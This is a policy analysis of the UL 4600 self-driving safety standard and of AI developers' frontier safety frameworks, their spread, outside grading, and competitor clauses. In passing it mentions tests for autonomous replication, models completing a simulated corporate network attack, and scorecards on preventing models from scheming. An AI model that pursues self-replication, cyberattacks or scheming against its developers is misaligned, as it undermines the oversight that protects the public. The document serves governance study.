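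The outcome can also stay private. Koopman confirms in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that companies do not have to show their safety case to the public or to any third party. The assessment report records how far the company met the standard's requirements and leaves out the contents of the safety case. A company that conforms receives no certificate unless it pays an outside body for one. Companies do not have to announce the result either, and when the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

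Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full safety case could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker which sensors are easiest to fool. Koopman suggested to the Washington group that a company could publish the top levels of its safety case without its code, and give the state a dashboard showing whether its numbers matched its predictions. Outsiders would learn far more from either than from a VSSA, but both are voluntary.

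### How safe is safe enough?

UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk, as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this leaves whoever writes the safety case to decide what "safe" means.

One company could therefore aim for one death per million hours of driving, roughly the rate for human drivers that Mobileye's researchers used in 2017. Another could aim for one per billion hours. Both could conform to UL 4600 with good evidence, although the first company's target would allow a thousand times as many deaths per hour of driving. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) said in its launch announcement that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. The third edition says that how much risk society should accept is outside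 its scope, along with other legal and policy questions.

That omission is easy to defend, but it leaves the company to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate if no government does. A panel of engineers, suppliers and insurers has no particular authority to make that decision. Prince also doubted that the committee would have had a standard even after five years if it had tried to prescribe requirements, because companies were using such different technologies in such different places. As it was, UL published one about two years after the first conversation with Wagner.

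In his FAQ, Koopman also rejects the idea that the standard came too early and would lock in old technology. The standard does not require any particular technology, and the panel can revise it whenever it needs to. It has had three editions in three years, which supports his argument.

A less obvious gap is human supervision. The standard covers vehicles operating without it, so road tests that rely on a safety driver are outside its scope. The first conversations about UL 4600 began in the weeks after the Tempe crash, yet the standard would not have directly addressed one of the main problems there, Uber's weak supervision of its test operators. Koopman told the Washington group that the standard was not about testing, although a company could use the same method to write a safety case for its test programme. Remote driving is mostly outside the scope too. The standard covers whether the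 car responds properly to a remote operator's commands, but not whether that person can drive it safely from a distance.

UL 4600 is specific enough that a company can fail it, for instance by ignoring a mandatory topic or relying only on crash counts. Someone outside the development team must check, though that person can work for the same company. This makes UL 4600 more rigorous than the VSSA, which has no requirements a company could fail, and IEEE 2846, which doesn't assign anyone to check. Failing UL 4600 has no consequence unless a customer, an insurer or a government imposes one.

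### A market for safety cases

In October 2020, six months after the first edition of UL 4600 came out, Edge Case Research gave a presentation to a partnership on mine automation. The firm had helped write the standard's requirements and was now explaining to potential customers why they needed help meeting them. In the slides, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) argue that traditional safety engineering is necessary but not sufficient for autonomy, and that "Developers need products to collect evidence of engineering processes and metrics". They then introduce UL 4600.

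UL has a similar interest. The non-profit that issues the standard has a related for-profit company, also known as UL, which assesses products against many standards and had a seat on the UL 4600 panel. UL also sells a four-day course on the standard, with an optional exam for a personal certificate valid for three years.

Koopman replies that companies do not have to pay a "toll", because they can assess themselves with their own staff and never hire Edge Case Research or UL. That is true, and it is better than a standard that makes one company's patented formula compulsory. Still, a small developer facing nearly 300 pages of prompts may find it cheaper to hire someone who knows them well than to train its own engineers, so the standard can create business for its authors.

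The drafters' commercial interest does not explain the text very well, however. Compulsory external assessment might have earned them more as consultants, and they argued for it in 2019. It would also have served the public by putting the safety case in front of someone who did not depend on the developer's success. The published version lets developers keep assessment in-house, which suits them better than it suits the consultants.

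### Who uses it

Companies that conform to UL 4600 don't have to say so, which makes it hard to know how many do. Koopman told the Washington group in 2020 that several companies had publicly committed to it. Fratrik and Nneji list 13 supporters, including Argo AI, Baidu, Nissan and the insurer Munich Re. Many of these also sat on the panel, and a company can support the standard without conforming to it.

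Uber and Aurora took the more visible step of publishing the outlines of their safety cases. Uber released its framework in July 2019, before the standard was finished, and allowed anyone to reuse it, so the framework and the standard may have influenced each other. Aurora's *Out on the Road* (2021) describes sharing the company's own framework. Prince observed that Aurora did not say in its document that it had used UL 4600, though she thought the elements were all there.

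Waymo kept more distance from UL 4600. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it "a suggested standard", seven months after it was published as an American national standard. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, says on its web page *Autonomous Vehicles* that vehicle makers and taxi companies have used the standard's processes and elements to build safety cases. The page does not name the companies or say whether any have met all the requirements. There is more evidence that companies have adopted the idea of a safety case than that they have adopted UL 4600's requirements.

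China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard in June 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). A Japanese research institute was studying it then. A Chinese version could matter more than the American original if Chinese officials required companies to meet it before selling or operating a vehicle, but adopting a standard does not by itself make it compulsory.

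In 2025 ISO published ISO 5083, a technical specification that covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which proposes a way to develop the safety argument alongside the vehicle, cites both ISO 5083 and UL 4600. The two need not compete, because UL 4600 already lets a company's safety case use work done for older ISO standards on electronic faults and the limits of sensors. A company could presumably use work done for ISO 5083 in the same way. A carmaker that sells worldwide may still prefer to start from the ISO document and treat UL 4600 as a checklist.

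### The safety case in Congress

When the Washington group asked about federal regulation, Koopman said it would be best for the industry to define minimum levels of safety before regulations came. The industry has not agreed on a minimum, but the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress on automated vehicles, would write the safety case into federal law. The bill passed a committee vote 12 to 11.

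One objection to the bill is that it would not routinely require companies to submit their safety cases to the government, which is also one of UL 4600's main weaknesses. A company that knows an official will read its safety case has a reason to fix weak arguments before launch. If officials are likely to ask for the document only after something has gone wrong, the company may put more effort into making it defensible in court.

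Requiring companies to submit safety cases routinely would achieve little without staff to read them. NHTSA allows its staff an hour for each VSSA, and most VSSAs are far shorter than a safety case written to answer nearly 300 pages of prompts. Filing safety cases unread might make things worse, since companies could tell the public that the government had them. Congress could instead require an outside assessor and have the agency review a sample, which would need fewer officials and restore the external check that UL 4600's drafters originally wanted.

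The BUILD America 250 Act includes provisions on trucking. UL had planned a separate standard for heavy trucks but instead added truck examples to the third edition of UL 4600, so truck developers already have criteria for writing a safety case. They would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A loaded truck at highway speed needs a long distance to stop. Stopping in its lane might be a tolerable response to unexpected snow on a quiet city street, but it could cause a serious crash on an interstate.

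## How did Anthropic's scaling policy become the template for other AI developers?

Under UL 4600, a company argues that a particular vehicle is safe for a stated use. Developers of general-purpose AI would struggle to do the same, because they don't know in detail what a new model can do until they have trained it. Their frameworks therefore tend to make safeguards depend on the results of testing the model. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by the end of 2025.

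### Where the idea came from

Much of the design came from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as being in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group's own outline, appeared a week later. It has five parts:

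- **Limits:** which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models
- **Protections:** which safeguards are needed to contain the risk
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will catch early warning signs
- **Response:** whether the developer will pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't improve quickly
- **Accountability:** how others can verify that the developer keeps its promises

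ARC Evals wanted the proposal to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium on AI development and those who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could accept a rule to stop if tests found danger and continue if they didn't. A company could sign up without first deciding how dangerous AI was, and if the dangerous abilities never appeared, the promise to pause would require little of it. Some readers worried that ARC Evals was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation, and in October 2023 it revised the text to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

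### How the first policy worked

Anthropic added a scheme of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for deadlier pathogens. Under the scheme, Anthropic would need stricter security and controls for more dangerous models. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet useful for causing a catastrophe.

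The comparison with laboratory biosafety levels is limited. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built. It defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic also set its own levels, while the government sets the ones for laboratories.

For biological weapons, the policy worked like this:

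1. **Threshold.** A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Abilities that someone could bring out cheaply, for less than 1% of the cost of training, also count.
2. **Test.** Anthropic looks for warning signs every three months and each time "effective compute" quadruples. Effective compute measures the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests are about what the model knows, so a model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses to explain it can still reach the threshold.
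3. **Safeguards.** Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must make it unlikely that terrorists or criminals could steal it. Before anyone uses the model, leading experts must spend at least dozens of hours trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and fail.
4. **Pause.** If a test gives a warning and the security isn't ready, Anthropic stops training and investigates. If the model has already passed the threshold, the company locks it down and considers deleting it.

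Anthropic set its tests to give an early warning. Suppose a test would first flag a model at 100 units of effective compute, and real danger begins at 600. A model at 99 units would not be flagged, but the next test would come at four times that level, 396, still well below 600. This works only if Anthropic knows the distance between the warning and the danger. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In the next version of the policy, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

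In 2023, Anthropic was still developing tests for the biological weapons threshold with outside experts. For another ASL-3 threshold, autonomous replication, it listed five sample tasks, and a model would cross the threshold by completing half of them at least once in ten tries.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests did not show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial was also inconclusive. The policy did get the safeguards built, which was probably its most important purpose. However, an outsider would have found it hard to show that Anthropic had acted too late, because even Anthropic could not tell when a model crossed the threshold that required them.

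### From one company to twelve

| Date | Event | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments | 3 |
| February 2025 | Deadline under the Seoul commitments | At least 8 |
| December 2025 | METR compares the published policies | 12 |
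| March 2026 | Latest count | 12 |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed release only if safeguards brought the rating down to medium or below. Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Like Anthropic, both companies tied testing to effective compute. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. The shared use of such an unusual measure suggests the companies were reading each other's work or getting advice from the same people.

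The British and South Korean governments then announced, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and define the risks it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later, making 20.

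*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the text probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. Three of the 20 signatories already had frameworks of the kind the governments were requesting, so the summit turned their existing practice into a commitment by the whole group.

The deadline seems to have worked. METR's list of February 8, 2025 named eight companies, and MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) reported that the number with frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least 12.

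The other eight signatories did not produce comparable documents. METR's December 2025 index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. None of the twelve companies that published comparable frameworks is Chinese, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the commitments.

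Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve companies in March 2026, but the number of documents has grown. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy by July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have added separate governance documents, partly to meet new laws.

### What the copies kept

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve policies for nine elements.

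| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for the model itself | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on use | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
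| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | |

Six companies' policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's contains four. Only seven policies have both a threshold and a condition for halting development, the two parts that gave the original policy its force. Every policy covers accountability, but METR counts a stated intention to set up oversight, which is easy to include.

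Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI were original Seoul signatories. They promised governments that they would not develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, then published policies in which METR found no conditions for halting development. Signing the joint text required little of them, because it left each company to write its own policy.

These counts also lump very different terms together. METR credits xAI with a threshold, but for biology and chemistry the company promises only that its model will answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. That measures how well the safeguards work, not how dangerous the model would be without them. But xAI's threshold is specific enough that a model could clearly fail to meet it, unlike most of the others.

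Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording of three companies' thresholds. The lower biological threshold of each breaks down as follows:

| | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Novice" actors | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
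| With what | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A set of reference scenarios |
| How much help | Significant | Meaningful | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about an amateur with some technical training, and OpenAI's definition of a novice is close to Anthropic's wording. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to the attacker's resources and measures harm rather than help, so a model could give an amateur real assistance and still fall below the threshold if the company judged a severe attack unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a 2025 model as a precaution, whereas Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.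 The models may have differed in capability, but the differences in wording could also lead the companies to different conclusions about equally capable models.

The choice of baseline also affects how easily a model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, so it doesn't change as AI improves. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. If those tools include rivals' chatbots, Amazon's threshold could become harder to reach as the chatbots improve. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

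Anterola and colleagues found much less agreement on higher biological thresholds. Google DeepMind publishes none, and OpenAI had not yet applied its own in published tests. Even at the lower level, the developers agree only on the wording, and Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold.

### Who carried the template

Besides introducing the idea, METR consulted "several parties" in 2023 and published sample language for each part of a policy. It has since written templates, including its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, that give companies behind the leading developers example thresholds to adapt. METR calls its drafts illustrative and does not recommend them, but it offers to help developers with their policies. A draft and free advice would have made it much easier for a company facing a summit deadline to publish a policy.

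There is less evidence that staff spread the template by changing employers. Christiano had worked at OpenAI before founding the organisation that ARC Evals grew out of. ARC Evals thanked Holden Karnofsky in 2023 for help with framing and language, and according to Williams and Freund, he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. These careers show how small the field is, but Karnofsky's move took expertise to the company that already had the oldest policy, so it does little to explain why rivals adopted theirs.

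The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a brief that gave companies a common description of what a framework should contain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) relies on the Forum when explaining what frameworks are. In Oxford's summary, a framework defines high-risk thresholds and the assessments and safeguards they trigger, but the summary does not include a pause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also names the Forum among the bodies it draws on. The Forum probably did more to standardise the documents than to persuade companies to write them, since its founders included the companies that wrote the first three.

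### How much was Anthropic's doing?

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt scaling policies. It later described this aim as a race to the top, and hoped that the policies would become voluntary standards or inform laws.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its scaling policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to build better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. Some companies had also started using classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, to block help with biological weapons. But the thresholds had not created much agreement about the risks, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, and dropped its promise to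 pause.

OpenAI took three months, which fits "a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight. Williams and Freund agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the wording supports them in at least one case. Anthropic's policy listed "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware" among the cyber abilities the company was watching, and Microsoft's framework uses almost the same words. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic's log lists no change to this passage in 2025, so the passage probably predates Microsoft's framework, which was out by February of that year.

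Other borrowings suggest that METR, then called ARC Evals, was the source. Its 2023 term for an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, "autonomous replication and adaptation", appears in the policies of both OpenAI and the start-up Magic, whereas Anthropic's first policy used "autonomous replication". The features that spread furthest, such as thresholds, testing and safeguards, were all in ARC Evals' outline. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not adopt the most distinctive part of Anthropic's version, its numbered levels based on biosafety. ARC Evals also predicted in September 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Anthropic's was already out, so only one more company had to produce one for the prediction to come true, and ARC Evals may have known that one was working on it.

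Government pressure explains some of the timing. Before its first AI summit, in November 2023, Britain encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI published its framework the month after that summit, and Google DeepMind published its own in the same month as the Seoul summit. All nine companies that published later have signed the Seoul commitments. But a government request was not enough by itself, since eight signatories had not published a comparable framework more than nine months after the deadline.

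Most likely, METR supplied most of the design, Anthropic showed that a leading developer would adopt it, and governments brought in most of the later companies. OpenAI might well have published something similar without Anthropic's example. But governments would probably have struggled to persuade 16 companies to promise frameworks in May 2024 if no company had yet written one.

A race to the top should also lead companies to improve on each other's policies, and the leader to respond. OpenAI did go further on cyberattacks by setting a threshold, while Anthropic deferred the question and then dropped the category in 2026. Anterola and colleagues describe how, that April, both companies' new models attempted a simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries, and OpenAI classed the model as high-risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview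 succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The company cautiously restricted the model's release anyway, though nothing in the policy required it to.

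## How rigorous are AI companies' frameworks when outsiders grade them?

METR recorded which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains, but a framework can include an element that commits the company to very little. Other groups have tried to grade how much the companies commit to, and some have also looked at what the companies did. Anthropic usually comes first in these studies, although it received only about a third of the available marks in the one based on the closest reading of the texts.

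### A close reading of the twelve texts

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They did the work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if the treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. Only the framework counted as evidence, so a company got no credit for good practice it described elsewhere.

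One researcher assigned the initial marks for three of the study's four parts, and a second did so for the fourth, on governance. Two others then reviewed all the marks for consistency. No two researchers independently scored the same material, so there is no agreement rate. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 marks, so readers can dispute any of them.

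Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop their practices. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. The novelty of AI therefore doesn't explain why the median company scored only a third of that.

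Several of the criteria correspond to the three parts of rigor.

| Part of rigor | What the graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a firm fail? | A measurable level of dangerous ability | Eight of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| | A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Does an outsider check? | External audit | G42 scored 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50% |
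| | A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 12 companies scored 0% |
| Is there a consequence? | A promise to halt development until safeguards are adequate | Four companies scored 50%, the other eight 25% or less |

One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is among the few that include a number. A model reaches that threshold if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Anthropic scored high for audit, but its outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, so they could confirm that it ran a test on schedule without assessing whether the test was any good.

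### Two statements of acceptable risk

One criterion is whether a company has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% and Google DeepMind 10%.

Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind says that its thresholds mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define either term. If a Meta model helped to run an enormous fraud, an outsider could point to the line in the framework that covers it, whereas Google DeepMind could answer a similar complaint by saying that the harm was not severe.

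But Meta's text also names the damage without giving a probability, and a limit on risk needs both. SaferAI's example of a full limit is a chance of less than 1% a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Without a probability, a reader cannot tell whether Meta would release a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of enabling such a fraud, or only one with a one-in-a-million chance. None of the twelve companies gives a probability. xAI came closer than Meta to a numerical limit by specifying more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. It scored 50% because it set no equivalent limit for losing control of a model.

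### Other graders and other rankings

SaferAI published company ratings based on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Its first ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and reports on individual models, so a company's score may have fallen since then even if its policy is no weaker.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the index's 37 indicators. The institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones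 confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives most weight to how companies assess risk and prevent their models from scheming against them. It also gives companies credit for publishing safety research.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their conduct by the end of 2024. Its researchers turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but the companies earned about 53% of the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the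 disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| AI Lab Watch | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | Not scored |

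Anthropic, the first mover, leads four of the five rows, but its lead over OpenAI in the first row is too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria counted equally, changing two of Anthropic's marks from 75% to 25% would lower its score by about 1.5 points, which is more than the reported gap. OpenAI's overall grade is also uncertain, since the institute lists it as a C in its tables but as a C-plus in one sentence of its text.

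The first two rows are also not fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when grading frameworks, though its own panel decided the marks.

Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on what graders assess. When they read only the frameworks, Meta scores one point higher, partly because it describes threats in more detail. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind scores four times as much as Meta. AI Lab Watch also counts safety research, so a company can earn points there even if its framework promises very little.

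### Kept and missed commitments

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because they came with a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported days after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept their promise. Meta and xAI now have frameworks, but Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence about 16 months after the deadline. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai did, and reviewers understood it to be deferring to government guidance.

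xAI missed a commitment of its own. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework promised to share such results. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded thresholds in a draft of the framework, and the final version, published a month later, left those thresholds out. A draft isn't a promise, but a company that drops a limit just after exceeding it should explain why. Stelling and colleagues report no explanation from xAI.

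Anthropic ran a round of tests late, a minor lapse by comparison, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards before its policy clearly required them.

OpenAI's framework faced a major test in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The framework promises to "halt further development" at that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work and slowed the model down. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that it also tightened its limits on testing.

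OpenAI gave its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18. It cited the early evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and described new work on security, monitoring and alignment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and said this called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released Astra by September 4, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

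The pause was only partial, but OpenAI announced it before concluding that Astra was at the Critical level. Once it reached that conclusion, OpenAI itself decided whether the new safeguards were good enough to justify going ahead. The framework clearly changed what the company did, and OpenAI gave up time and computing as a result. But an outsider could not say with confidence whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company was judging its own safeguards under rules it was still rewriting.

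None of the grades above reflects this. The latest evidence used in any of them is from June 2026, and Stelling and colleagues graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### What the graders reward

All these studies depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, the best mark in the SaferAI study for that category, after writing nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. A company with equally good security and a shorter document would have scored lower. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true.

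Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one to tell the institute how its external testing related to internal use of the model, and it admitted that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then advised OpenAI to assess these risks earlier. Its rivals may test just as late, but they had not disclosed their timing for the reviewers to criticise.

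Companies can also earn credit almost automatically. In the White House study, most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got a point for having a forum to share information, since all had joined the same government consortium. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting models from theft, though some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The study gives the average on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores it reports average 17%.

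Graders also choose criteria that suit their own views. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. The call is a policy position, and a company could reject it and still test its models carefully. The effect on the overall grade is probably small, because each criterion is one of ten indicators in one of six areas and would make up a sixtieth of the total if the weights were equal.

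SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, and scored 90% for its audits, its risk committee and several other items. SaferAI disclosed its role, and anyone can read the promises in the framework. But a framework written with a grader's help will naturally cover what that grader looks for. G42 may also find strict promises easier to make because it is not among the companies with the most capable models.

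### Were the copies as strict?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish frameworks, scored 34% and 33%, and Google DeepMind, the third, scored 20%. The nine companies that published later average 16%, and none reaches 25%. Scores on the White House commitments show a similar decline. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, average 69%, while the eight that joined two months later average 45%.

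Many of the later companies build less capable models, so they may have had less reason to write a detailed policy. But that doesn't explain why Meta and xAI scored well below Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues count both among the five leading developers, and both had earlier frameworks to learn from.

Companies copied some parts better than others. Ten of the twelve got at least half marks for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer gave anyone the job of challenging that decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for this in any detail, eight companies scored zero on that criterion, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A framework combining the best existing texts on governance would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Governance needed less invention than any other part of a framework, because banks and nuclear operators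 have used risk committees and auditors for decades.

Companies that copied the first framework therefore lost some of its rigor, though it was not very rigorous to begin with. A company that had copied Anthropic's 2025 policy word for word would have scored about twice as high as the average latecomer. But its policy would still have limited outside review to procedure and set almost no measurable standard for its safeguards.

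## What happens to a company's commitments when rivals do not match them?

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy does not include that commitment. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Its policy had always made some allowance for reckless competitors, and the allowance had grown over time.

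### Wider exceptions

A competitor clause is a term that makes a firm's safeguards depend on what rival firms do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have them too.

| Policy | When the company may weaken its safeguards | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | AI must be useful in the defence |
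| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it adds little overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
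| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not spelled out |

Anthropic's 2023 exception would rarely have applied to ordinary competition. The 2024 clause could apply as soon as a company with a comparable model had weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would decide whether the safeguards were equivalent. The clause appeared in a footnote, but as Williams and Freund point out, it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

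OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain more careful than the rival it is responding to. Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and might not adopt them unless others do. Anthropic moved close to that position in 2026.

The idea of an exception to these commitments goes back to METR's original outline, in a passage that Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company using the exception would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

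### What version 3 promises

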